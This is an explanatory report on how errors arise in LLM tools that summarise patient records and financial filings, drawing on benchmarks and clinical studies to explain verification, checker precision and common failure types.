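# Verifying and Debugging Language-Model Analysis in Healthcare and Finance

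## What the tools do and why their errors are hard to see

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces its output piece by piece. Hospitals and financial firms use LLMs to read documents that their staff have little time to read in full. A clinician may want a summary of ten years of notes before a short appointment, and an analyst may want to know how a company's profits changed between two annual reports. Both use the LLM as part of an analysis tool, the complete product that also includes document search, calculations, instructions and a display.

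Any of those parts can introduce an error. Verification means determining whether an output is correct and supported by its source. Debugging means finding the step that introduced an error, fixing it, and checking that it stays fixed. A clinician can verify one summary by comparing it with the chart. Debugging usually requires someone who can see inside the tool, and a clinician who didn't build it generally can't.

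### From question to answer

Two invented requests show the steps. In the first, a hospital doctor taking over the care of a 71-year-old woman asks for a summary of her kidney function and medicines over the past year. In the second, an analyst asks how a manufacturer's operating margin (operating profit divided by revenue) changed between its 2024 and 2025 annual reports.

The wording of a question can be ambiguous. For example, "operating margin" could mean the figure under accounting rules or the adjusted figure that the company's management prefers. The tool chooses one meaning, often without showing which.

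The next step, retrieval, selects the documents or passages the model sees before it answers. These might be laboratory results, prescriptions and clinic notes for the doctor, or the pages with the income statements for the analyst. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval in ChatEHR, a tool that Stanford Medicine built into its electronic health record. The user picks data sources and a time range from a menu, and the software extracts the matching entries. It then chooses a model based on the length of the material. If the material is too long for that model to take in at once, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. If the user picks a twelve-month range, the model never receives a kidney test from thirteen months ago, and later steps can't recover it.

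Other tools search more widely. Yuksel (2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that draws on patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and the medical literature. An answer from such a tool can mix facts about the patient with general medical knowledge, and the reader needs to tell them apart.

The model then has to match every value it received to the right date, unit, row and column, which is difficult. A record may list the same medicine three times: when a doctor started it, when the dose changed and when someone stopped it. An income statement puts two years side by side, sometimes in thousands and sometimes in millions, with losses in brackets.

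Tools also differ in how they do arithmetic. Suppose the manufacturer had revenue of £400 million and operating profit of £48 million in 2024, then £440 million and £44 million in 2025. Its operating margin fell two percentage points, from 12% to 10%. Some tools use ordinary program code to calculate such figures, while others have the model generate them the same way it generates any other word.

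Finally, the model writes the answer and the tool displays it. The model chooses what to include and how to connect it, and a connecting word such as "because" adds another claim. The display may include source links, which point from a statement to the passage, table cell or record entry it is based on. The doctor sees a paragraph, but not the time range, the omitted passages or the intermediate numbers, unless someone designed the screen to show them.

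### Four properties of a correct output

Someone who acts on an output relies on four properties at once. The facts it takes from the source must really be there (support). It must leave out nothing that matters to the question (completeness). Every derived figure must follow from its inputs (correct calculation), and the facts must bear out the meaning that the output gives them (correct interpretation). An output can have any three of these and lack the fourth:

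- **No support.** The doctor's summary covers all the relevant tests and medicines, works out the change in kidney function correctly and rightly describes it as a decline. It also includes the remark that the patient has never smoked. No entry in the record mentions smoking. This is an unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, and it remains one even if the patient really never smoked.
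- **Not complete.** A summary gives every medicine accurately, adds up the daily doses without a slip and explains correctly what each drug is for. It leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy.
- **Wrong calculation.** The analyst's answer has the right revenue for both years and correctly describes the change as growth, but puts the growth at 9.1%. The true figure is 10%; the tool divided the £40 million increase by the later year's revenue instead of the earlier year's.
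- **Wrong interpretation.** The answer gives the two margins correctly and mentions that 2025 profit includes an £11 million charge for closing a factory. It concludes that the ordinary business became less profitable. Without the charge the 2025 margin would have been 12.5%, so the ordinary business became more profitable.

The 9.1% error also illustrates how verification differs from debugging. Verification ends once the analyst knows that the figure should be 10%. Debugging requires finding out whether the calculation step used the wrong divisor, or the reading step took a number from the wrong column, which was then divided correctly. Typing in the right figure fixes this answer, but the fault will still be there when the tool analyzes the next company.

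Published measurements rarely cover all four properties. Shah and colleagues, for instance, estimated that ChatEHR's summaries contained 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no basis in the source text) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradict it) per summary. These estimates do not include omissions.

### How widely hospitals and financial firms use them

The best figures for American hospitals come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes LLMs. They used it mostly for tasks other than record analysis. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from recordings of consultations.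 Fewer hospitals used it to summarise existing records: 34% generated discharge summaries, 33% summarised charts for nursing handoff and 26% summarised them when a patient moved to another place of care.

*Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper from Idem Labs, a consultancy that sells audits of clinical AI, gives a lower figure of roughly half of US hospitals using generative AI within their health records by the end of 2025. That figure comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. From this, the paper projected that half would be using it by the end of 2025. Idem Labs reported the projection as fact, a human example of correct numbers with a wrong interpretation. The later survey measured 61% for AI built into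 the health record, which is the fair comparison because the 2024 question excluded standalone tools.

Use has grown since the survey closed. In February 2026 Epic, the largest American supplier of health-record software, reported that clinicians were using its chart-summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the level of November 2025. Idem Labs' paper also repeats this figure, this time matching the original. More than 300 health systems were using Epic's clinician and nurse summaries by August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). These are Epic's own counts, and they don't measure how often anyone checked a summary against the chart.

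Finance has no equally detailed survey of tasks. FINRA regulates American broker-dealers, and *GenAI*, part of its annual oversight report, names summarising and extracting information as the top use among its member firms. The range of uses is widening quickly. *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that FINRA's previous report listed three uses and the December 2025 report added a dozen. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, quotes some of the additions, including financial modelling and forecasting and finding "trends, correlations, or anomalies in complex datasets".

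The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 financial firms in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators caution that the two groups of respondents differ. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) to support decisions, but only 2% had agents that could act with little human involvement. So in most firms a person still acts on the output. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the systems, and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material to their business.

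### What an error costs and why it stays hidden

As an example of an inaccuracy, Shah and colleagues describe a summary that gives a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. If the value is potassium in millimoles per litre, the two numbers are at opposite ends of the usual normal range, so neither looks odd. But a doctor about to prescribe a diuretic that lowers potassium needs to know which is correct.

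A mistake of this kind can outlast the decision it first affected. Clinicians copy from earlier notes, and after a few copies the wrong value looks as if several people had confirmed it independently. According to Idem Labs, this begins when a clinician signs a note that contains generated text. The clinician becomes the text's recorded author, and the system's log may not separate what the software wrote from what the clinician changed. This mechanism is hard to dispute, but the firm profits from alarm about it, and its claim that most hospitals' logs are too coarse needs better evidence than it offers.

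In finance, these errors can lose people money or mislead readers of published figures. An investor who takes the manufacturer's 10% margin as a sign of decline may sell shares in a business that is improving. If the tool misses a debt in the notes to the accounts, a lender may approve a loan it would otherwise have refused. If a wrong figure gets into a company's published report, it reaches people who have no reason to suspect that a tool was used.

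In both sectors, the wording gives little warning of an error because the same process generates supported and unsupported sentences in the same style. FINRA includes this in its definition of a hallucination, which is inaccurate or misleading information "presented as factual information". A broken spreadsheet formula often produces a visible error code, but a wrong growth rate of 9.1% may look more careful than a correct "about 10%". Omissions are even harder to see because a paragraph that leaves out an allergy has no visible gap.

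People also use these tools so that they do not have to read the source. In an Epic survey reported by Fierce Healthcare, 68% of users said that visit summaries including notes from other organisations had shown them patient information they would not otherwise have found. This is helpful, but it also means that those users could not check the new information against what they already knew. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, makes errors even harder to catch. Hospitals cannot rely on complaints to reveal the problem either. Yuksel found that users at the European hospital sent less feedback once the assistant became routine.

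Research on stock analysts suggests that attention for checking can be scarce. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. The data supplier FactSet added an LLM-based assistant to its platform in December 2023, and the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Compared with other reports, those citing FactSet after the change drew on 26% more distinct sources and were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts who had complex portfolios or small teams, or who revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

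Xue and colleagues tested whether the assistant had supplied worse information by training a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same observable inputs. The model's accuracy did not fall, and they conclude that human attention had become the bottleneck. The study is limited because the researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used the assistant, and they did not count errors in the assistant's answers. Still, the result is a warning against relying on busy people to check everything.

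### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Automatic checking is the natural response, and later sections examine several kinds. A checker is any automatic process, rule-based or model-based, that judges an output. Three numbers describe its performance. Recall is the share of errors it catches, the false positive rate is the share of correct items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are errors.

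If 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong, a checker with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 18 of the errors. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct statements.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct statements | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Precision is therefore 18 divided by 67, or about 27%. Nearly three alarms in four are false, from a checker whose other two numbers sound excellent. The reason is that correct statements outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of mistakes on them produces more alarms than the errors do. In general, if *p* is the share of statements that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

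precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 200 of the 1,000 statements were wrong instead of 20, the same checker would raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, for a precision of about 82%. A supplier who tests a checker on a collection with many planted errors can therefore report a higher precision than a hospital or bank will see in daily use. The precision of an unchanged checker also falls as the tool improves and makes fewer errors.

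If a summary contains 20 statements, the 1,000 statements fill 50 summaries, and the 67 flags give the user more than one to check per summary, on average. A user who checks every flag will usually find that the record supports the statement, and two wrong statements will still go unflagged. The table also leaves out omissions. An allergy that the tool failed to mention is not among the 1,000 statements, so a checker could reach 100% recall on this count and miss every omission.

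## How financial analyses go wrong

A question about change over time is harder to answer correctly than a question about one figure. The tool needs two values of the same measure, for the same company, from the right two periods and calculated on the same basis, and must compare them in the right order. A mistake in any of these can lead it to report a rise when the measure fell.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on questions of this kind in *Fin-RATE*. Their benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, covers documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2020 and 2025. They also analyzed three wrong answers in detail, so we can compare real failures with the invented example of a manufacturer whose operating margin fell from 12% in 2024 to 10% in 2025.

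### How a tool comes to report a false trend

An analysis can go wrong at retrieval. A company's annual reports repeat headings and much of their wording each year, so a search for the 2024 report may return the 2023 one. If the manufacturer's margin in 2023 was 9%, the tool compares 9% with 10% and reports a rise. Both figures are real, and a source link would open a real report.

A search can also return a competitor's filing, or the model can mix up two companies while reading. One answer that Jiang and colleagues examine compares the 2020 finances of two companies, Houston and Cadiz. The model credited Cadiz with Houston's improved liquidity (ability to pay its bills) and the financing behind it, when Cadiz's cash position had actually got worse. It also used data from 2021.

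Even with the right documents, the model can attach values to the wrong years. If it swaps the manufacturer's 12% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, a two-point fall becomes a two-point rise. The model made this error on a question about where a company earned its revenue. The correct answer was a fall from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023. The model produced both percentages but swapped their years, and it listed several trends that contradicted each other. Its answer would have passed a check that only confirmed that 65% and 70% appear in the filings.

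Sometimes the model fails to find a value and invents one. Suppose it misses the manufacturer's operating profit for 2024 and writes £36 million instead of £48 million. Dividing by revenue of £400 million gives a margin of 9%. The arithmetic is correct, but the margin again seems to have risen. In the real case, the model was calculating a current ratio, which is a company's short-term assets divided by the debts it must pay within a year. Both numbers were on the balance sheet, but the model made up its own and reported the opposite of the true change.

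Restated figures cause a subtler problem, because they leave two official values for the same year. A company may revise the previous year's figures in its new annual report when it corrects a mistake or sells part of its business. Suppose the manufacturer sold a division in 2025. Its 2025 report leaves the division out of both years and gives 2024 revenue as £360 million and operating profit as £32.4 million, a margin of 9%. On this basis, the margin rose from 9% in 2024 to 10% in 2025. A tool that takes the 2024 margin of 12% from the original report and the 2025 margin of 10% from the new one will report a fall, even though both figures match their sources.

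The model may also fail to compare the years. When asked how the margin changed, it writes one accurate paragraph about 2024 and another about 2025. The user then has to work out the change and check whether both paragraphs use the same definition of margin. This was the most common of these faults in the multi-year part of the benchmark, though it seems the mildest.

### What Fin-RATE tested and found

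The benchmark has 7,500 questions about 43 companies in 36 industries, with 2,500 questions for each of three tasks. Detail questions need one passage from one filing. Comparison questions compare companies in the same sector and need 5.6 passages on average. Tracking questions follow one company over several years and need three. Jiang and colleagues tested 17 models on these questions: three versions of OpenAI's closed models, ten general models that anyone can download, and four models with special training in finance.

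In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model the correct passages, so retrieval could not cause errors. Human experts answered the same questions. In a second experiment, on 500 questions per task, search software chose five passages for the model to use.

| Task | Human experts | Best model, correct passages supplied | Average of all 17 models | Best model, passages from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
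| Detail | 92.4% | 57.5% (Fin-R1) | 28.8% | 26.2% (GPT-5) |
| Comparison | 82.7% | 43.6% (GPT-5) | 10.1% | 10.8% (GPT-5) |
| Tracking | 85.9% | 43.5% (GPT-5) | 14.4% | 18.8% (GPT-5) |

On average, accuracy fell by 18.6 percentage points from detail to comparison questions and by 14.4 from detail to tracking questions. (The paper's abstract attaches these two figures to the wrong tasks, but its table of results makes the order clear.)

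To explain the failures, the researchers read many wrong answers and sorted the errors into thirteen types:

- **Retrieval:** the search misses the needed passage, ranks it too low, or buries it among distracting material.
- **Generation:** the model invents content, contradicts itself, infers more than the evidence allows, or fails to combine several pieces of evidence.
- **Finance:** the answer has a rounding error, a wrong unit or scale, a wrong period, or a wrong formula.
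- **Comprehension:** the model misreads the question or loses the relevant part of a long text.

They split two of these types further. Invented content, for example, includes invented numbers, invented comparisons and invented trends.

In the tracking task, 35.4% of errors came from misreading the question. Models often treated a question about a trend as a request for a summary of each year. Invented trends made up 8.4% of errors and wrong periods 5.0%. These shares should not be added together, because one answer can have several errors and the paper charts broad and finer error types separately. Three models assigned the labels, and a label counted if any of them chose it, which probably inflates the totals. The ranking is still useful to an analyst. Answers that never address the change are more common and easy to spot, while values from the wrong period are much harder to notice.

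Models scored lower when they had to retrieve evidence than when they were given the correct passages. GPT-5 scored about 43% on all three tasks with the correct passages, but only 11% on comparison questions when it relied on search. Fin-R1, the best model on detail questions, dropped from 57.5% to 10.8%. For comparison questions, even the best search method placed less than 10% of the needed evidence among its first ten results. For 57.6% of questions about several companies, retrieval found no evidence on at least one of them. In the tracking task, keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for search by meaning, but search by meaning was better at collecting evidence about several companies.

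The experiment ran only one fairly basic search per question. A tool that can check its results for missing companies and search again should do better. But the experiment shows that a model's reading ability helps little if the search doesn't find the right page.

### How much the scores prove

The scores count "partial" answers, which are factually sound but leave out a key point, as failures. Of GPT-5's 2,500 answers to tracking questions, 1,088 were correct, 791 partial, 592 incorrect and 29 off-topic or empty. Its 56% failure rate therefore overstates how often it was wrong. About 24% of its answers stated something false or contradictory, and another 32% omitted something. The human experts gave 40 incorrect answers, or 1.6%, so GPT-5 was still wrong about fifteen times as often as they were.

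The average drop in scores from detail questions to the other tasks also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 scored 43.0% on detail, 43.6% on comparison and 43.5% on tracking. The drop came from weaker models, many of which gave no usable answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave 1,517 off-topic or empty responses to the 2,500 comparison questions, which came with an average of nearly 44,000 words of source text. These failures mostly reflect difficulty with long text, so they are weak evidence of whether a model that can read the text will confuse one year with another.

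DeepSeek-V3.2, an LLM, wrote the questions and reference answers. For comparison and tracking questions, it worked from model-written summaries of the filings. Two models then screened the results, and people checked every surviving question against the filings and recalculated the numbers. This should have removed most factual mistakes, but it cannot make the questions typical of an analyst's work. One tracking question is about how the products of Agilysys, a hotel-software company, changed between two years. A complete answer must mention both the new product names and the move towards cloud software, though a sensible analyst might mention only one. The paper's list of sections for tracking questions covers business descriptions, risk factors, legal proceedings and documents for shareholder meetings, but not financial statements, so the error shares above may not hold for questions about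 margins or debt.

Three of the models under test, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, also graded the answers. GPT-5's verdict carried 74% of the weight on comparison and tracking, the two tasks where GPT-5 came first. Jiang and colleagues compared the combined verdicts with human grading on 4,500 answers and found 89% to 90% agreement, though they had tuned the weights to maximise it. Even if every disagreement had lowered GPT-5's score, correcting them all would still leave it about 30 points behind the experts on both tasks. The grading therefore does not explain the gap between models and people, though it could have affected which model came first.

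The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since the newest ones date from 2025.

### Scores in the second half of 2026

More recent results vary widely with the test used. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5 scored 81% on questions from annual reports when it had access to tools such as database queries and code. The same model scored 43% on Fin-RATE, so neither number can be taken as its general accuracy in finance.

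Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* is closer to an analyst's daily work. The models it tests search SEC filings and the web themselves and have a calculator. Each question has several checks, and a model that fails an essential one scores zero for that question. On 9 June 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide by AllMind, which sells financial research software, gives a top score of 60.6% at the end of August.

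These scores include partial credit. In June no model passed every check on more than 46% of questions, a figure more relevant to someone who wants to use an answer without redoing it. Results also varied by type of work. The best models exceeded 70% on extracting and calculating reported figures, and reached the mid-60s on following changes in a company's disclosures, which includes restating earlier years to match a new format. The best score on financial modelling, which chains many calculations together, was 23%.

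A low score does not always mean a bad answer. In one example that Vals AI publishes, the question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer. Insurers owe these rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The model gave that share as 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025 and correctly concluded that 2020 was closer. It lost marks because the graders expected the answer that Centene owed no rebate in either year. The model had answered that the company as a whole owed none but that some of its local plans did. That answer, which cited an $87.5 million payment in Missouri, looks more careful than the expected one.

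*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) covers broader tasks, such as finding companies that meet several conditions or surveying an industry. Experts wrote 220 requests and 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria. The highest score, 56.0%, went to a system from Samaya AI, which built the benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The system's results by difficulty are more informative. It met 80% of the essential criteria on easy requests, 63% on medium ones and 37% on hard ones. An easy request might be for the profit forecast in one company's latest earnings call, while a hard one might require identifying a company in one filing and then tracing its revenue through several others. Zhang and colleagues consider tests that require only a reported figure largely solved.

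Professional analysts still outscored AI on complete research reports, averaging 2.84 against 2.31 on the four-point quality scale of a benchmark called Deep FinResearch Bench, according to AllMind. Systems released since August may have narrowed these gaps. For now, the evidence supports trusting a good tool much more to find one stated figure than to build a comparison from several filings.

### When a summary changes the recommendation

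Benchmarks of this kind compare an answer with a reference. They can miss errors that arise when one model summarises a document and another model, or a person, makes a decision from the summary. The decision may differ from one based on the full document, even if every sentence of the summary is true.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used 300 quarterly management discussions, in which executives explain their company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. An LLM reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the summaries and the full documents separately. They classified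 what each text implied for the share's return over the next quarter as "bear" (a loss of more than 5%), "neutral" or "bull" (a gain of more than 5%), which correspond roughly to sell, hold and buy.

LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions would change even without a summary. To measure this, the researchers had the models read the full text again and counted how often the decision changed. They averaged all results over the two decision models.

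| | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed on rereading the full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Decision changed on reading the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 24.5 | 19.2 |

For the 300 management discussions, that is about 94 changed decisions with the summary, compared with 21 without it. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, a newsletter post about the study, describes these as changes from buy to sell or the reverse, but the study counted any change of label, including the smaller step from neutral to bull.

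The main suspected cause is lost context. Lee and colleagues split the management discussions into individual facts and used a model to separate headline results from the facts that qualify them, such as a comparison with last year or a warning that a gain will not recur. Qualifying facts made up 25% of the original documents but 9% of the summaries. When the researchers added the missing qualifications back to summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of those decisions returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts instead returned 16% to 19%. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, where adding qualifications returned 33% of decisions and adding other facts returned 19% to 27%. Lost context is therefore part of the explanation, but most of the changed decisions did not change back.

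An earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin shows the effect. Management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme, was still too uncertain to quantify, and warned that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes. One summary described munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and left out the warning about older programmes. Gemini classified that summary as "bull", but classified both the full transcript and a second summary that kept the two qualifications as "neutral".

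When the researchers told the summarising model to keep the comparisons and caveats that give each point its meaning, the share of decisions that changed fell to 21.2% for management discussions and 22.1% for earnings calls. A more elaborate method, in which a model checked two competing summaries against the source and picked one, brought both figures just below 20%, still about three times the rate from rereading. Doubling the summaries' length to 40 bullet points did not solve the problem either.

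The study had no correct answers to compare with, so the changed decisions were not necessarily worse. The paper's closest evidence on accuracy is a trial in a commercial forecasting product, where forecasts of share returns were less accurate with plain summaries than with the full documents. With summaries chosen by the more elaborate method, forecasts scored 8.3% higher than with the full documents on a measure of how well predicted returns matched the actual ranking. The trial covered one product over three quarters, and the paper gives only relative changes. The decision models were also small and cheap, and a human analyst might notice that a summary sounds too confident. Even so, checking that every bullet point in a summary matches the filing does not establish that the summary supports the same decision.

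### Invented figures in finance-trained models

Some suppliers offer models fine-tuned, or trained further, on financial text. In Fin-RATE's tests, one such model, Fin-R1, beat every other model on detail questions but correctly answered only 3.3% of comparison questions and 9.7% of tracking questions. The researchers found that finance-trained models handled terminology and numbers well but often filled gaps with familiar financial patterns.

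Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied this habit in a controlled experiment. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small general model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on 3,500 examples that also included financial questions and calculations. The original model and both trained versions then summarised 240 short texts, 160 artificial and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, only words and perhaps percentages, so any sum of money in their summaries must have been invented.

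The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of these cases. The version trained on financial writing did so in 96.7%, and the version with added calculations in 90.0%. Many of the inventions were the same few phrases. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of all summaries by the version with added calculations, whatever the source text was about. When one source reported that data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, the original model repeated the figure correctly. The two fine-tuned versions gave growth rates between 11% and 14% and added revenue and cash-flow figures that were not in the text.

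Poor arithmetic does not explain this. In a separate test, training on calculations alone raised the share of answers within 1% of the correct value from zero to 32%. Li and Liu conclude that their training taught the models what a financial summary usually contains, but not to leave a figure out when the source has none. Their experiment used one small, older model and mostly artificial training examples, so the rates do not apply to the large models in current products. But the findings are a good reason to ask the supplier of a "finance-trained" tool how the tool behaves when a figure is missing.

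Li and Liu also sorted invented content by how hard it is to detect. Sums with a currency sign are the easiest, because simple software can find them and search for them in the source. For quantities without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", the software must recognise the number and work out what it refers to. Checking claims without an amount, such as "revenue increased" or "debt remained stable", requires understanding the text. They put unsupported percentages in this group too.

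| Share of all 240 summaries flagged | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with a currency | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Quantities without a currency | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Claims without an amount | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The abstract gives 98% where the table of results has 90.8%.)

The detector was unreliable. On real reports that contained amounts, it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries for sums of money that the model had copied correctly. It was also supposed to count a phrase like "USD 3.3 billion" both as a sum of money and as a quantity without a currency. But on texts that had no amounts, it recorded no invented quantities without a currency, even though the fine-tuned models invented sums for nearly all of those texts. The 0.8% and 96.7% above are more trustworthy because those source texts contained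 no amounts to copy.

The software was weakest at checking claims without an amount. The original model had the highest flag rate, at 17.9%, but when the researchers read a sample of its flagged summaries, almost all were faithful paraphrases. The software had flagged words such as "increased" and "stable" without checking whether the source supported them. False trends are often described in the same way, so catching them requires comparing the meaning of each claim with the record.

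## How readings of patient records go wrong

Nobody reconciles a patient's record the way accountants reconcile a company's annual report before it is published. Doctors, nurses and laboratories add to the record for years, often in shorthand, and an entry can go out of date within days but stay in the record. A tool that summarises the record has to find the entries that matter, work out which are still true, and keep any doubts their writers expressed, and it can fail at any of these steps. Published rates of invented content range from about 1% to more than 40%, largely because researchers counted different things, so it is hard to say how often these tools fail.

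### Notes the model never reads and facts it leaves out

Ten physicians at UC San Diego tested an early version of Epic's summary tool in August and September 2024. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed their written comments on 147 summaries. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together, and long notes used this up quickly. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. The researchers counted 27 comments of this kind.

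Newer models take in far more text, but that solves only part of the problem. A draft written overnight can't include what happens the next morning, and a tool that reads only notes will miss a biopsy result that nobody has typed into one. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports that physicians ran into both problems in a 2025 pilot at Stanford. The Epic tool tested at a Dutch hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) also received laboratory results and scan findings only if a clinician had mentioned them in a note.

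Models also omit facts from notes they have read. One San Diego summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes did. There were 46 comments about missing information and five about invented or wrong information. Kahl and colleagues partly blame the tool's single fixed set of instructions, since an emergency physician and a family doctor need different information from the same chart.

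TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* lists three kinds of omission that the Stanford physicians reported: plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the summary mentioned but did not emphasise enough. A short summary can often leave out a stable condition, but leaving out doubts about the diagnosis makes it look more certain than it was.

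### What the model adds

A model may fill a gap in a document with what such documents usually contain, much as the finance-trained models in Li and Liu's experiment filled gaps with sums of money. Emergency departments usually tell patients whom to see next and when to come back. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025), two OpenAI models summarised 100 visits to a San Francisco hospital. Reviewers counted 11 invented follow-up arrangements and 7 invented sets of advice on when to return. One summary included follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the doctor's note.

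Models can also produce numbers that are not in the record. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwanese hospitals whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to confirm every note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, and the software now displays the recorded values directly.

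A model can also report that a patient doesn't have a sign or symptom when the record contains no information about it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators reviewed 1,469 responses from a tool that advises primary-care clinicians in Africa. One response stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, which a reader would take to mean that someone had checked, but the clinician had recorded nothing about the patient's hydration.

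The same evaluators found 50 responses with invented or clinically wrong content, and 14 of these involved a misidentified drug or a wrongly expanded abbreviation. In one case the clinician had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision". Abbreviations vary by clinic and specialty, so the model has to guess their meaning from context. Once it has written out the wrong phrase, the reader no longer sees an abbreviation to question. The tool also missed local context when it flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which evaluators considered normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

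### Time, certainty and cause

Some of the hardest errors to catch contain only facts from the record. One of the San Francisco summaries gave the final plan as waiting for laboratory results and advice from psychiatry. That was the plan when one doctor handed over to another, but by the end of the visit it had changed to "safe for discharge".

Similarly, a summary can list a medicine that the patient no longer takes. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with kidney disease took ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, until her doctor stopped it in March. A later summary that relies on a January note will list ibuprofen as a current medicine because of a real but outdated entry.

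A summary can also turn a suspected diagnosis into a confirmed one. A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung may write "?PE", for pulmonary embolism, and order a scan. If the summary drops the question mark, the next doctor reads a confirmed diagnosis and may continue a blood thinner that the patient does not need. The scan that ruled out the clot may be in a part of the record that the tool does not read. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, which tested patient-friendly heart-scan reports, a model went beyond the record by inferring from a single fault in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. This was the only hallucination that reviewers found in 60 reports.

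One wrong word in a summary can affect a patient's care. In San Diego, a cardiologist's note said a patient had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, but the summary called it moderate. (The paper's discussion swaps the two words, but the physician's comment is clear.) A patient with severe stenosis may need a new valve, so a doctor who trusts the summary could wait too long to treat it.

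Models also give reasons that the record does not support. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary-care records, includes a summary that correctly reported an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine but wrongly attributed it to "worsening control". In the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the treatment was working.

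Checking a summary against the patient record does not reveal errors that the summary copied from the record. Eyal Klang, who leads work on generative AI at Mount Sinai in New York, told HIT Consultant (2026) that models tend to treat confident medical language as true even when it is clearly false. A summary may therefore repeat a colleague's mistake or something an earlier tool made up.

### When the source is a conversation

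Tools that draft notes from consultations first transcribe the audio, and a model then writes the note from the transcript. If the software transcribes "fifteen" milligrams as "fifty", the model can write a clear prescription for the wrong dose. Unless the hospital keeps the recording, nobody can later check which number the doctor said.

*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* tested such a tool on 68 visits to an orthopaedic office. The physicians scored six notes three or lower out of five because of serious inaccuracies. In five of these, the tool put background words or fragments of conversation in important parts of the note. The sixth repeated a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken.

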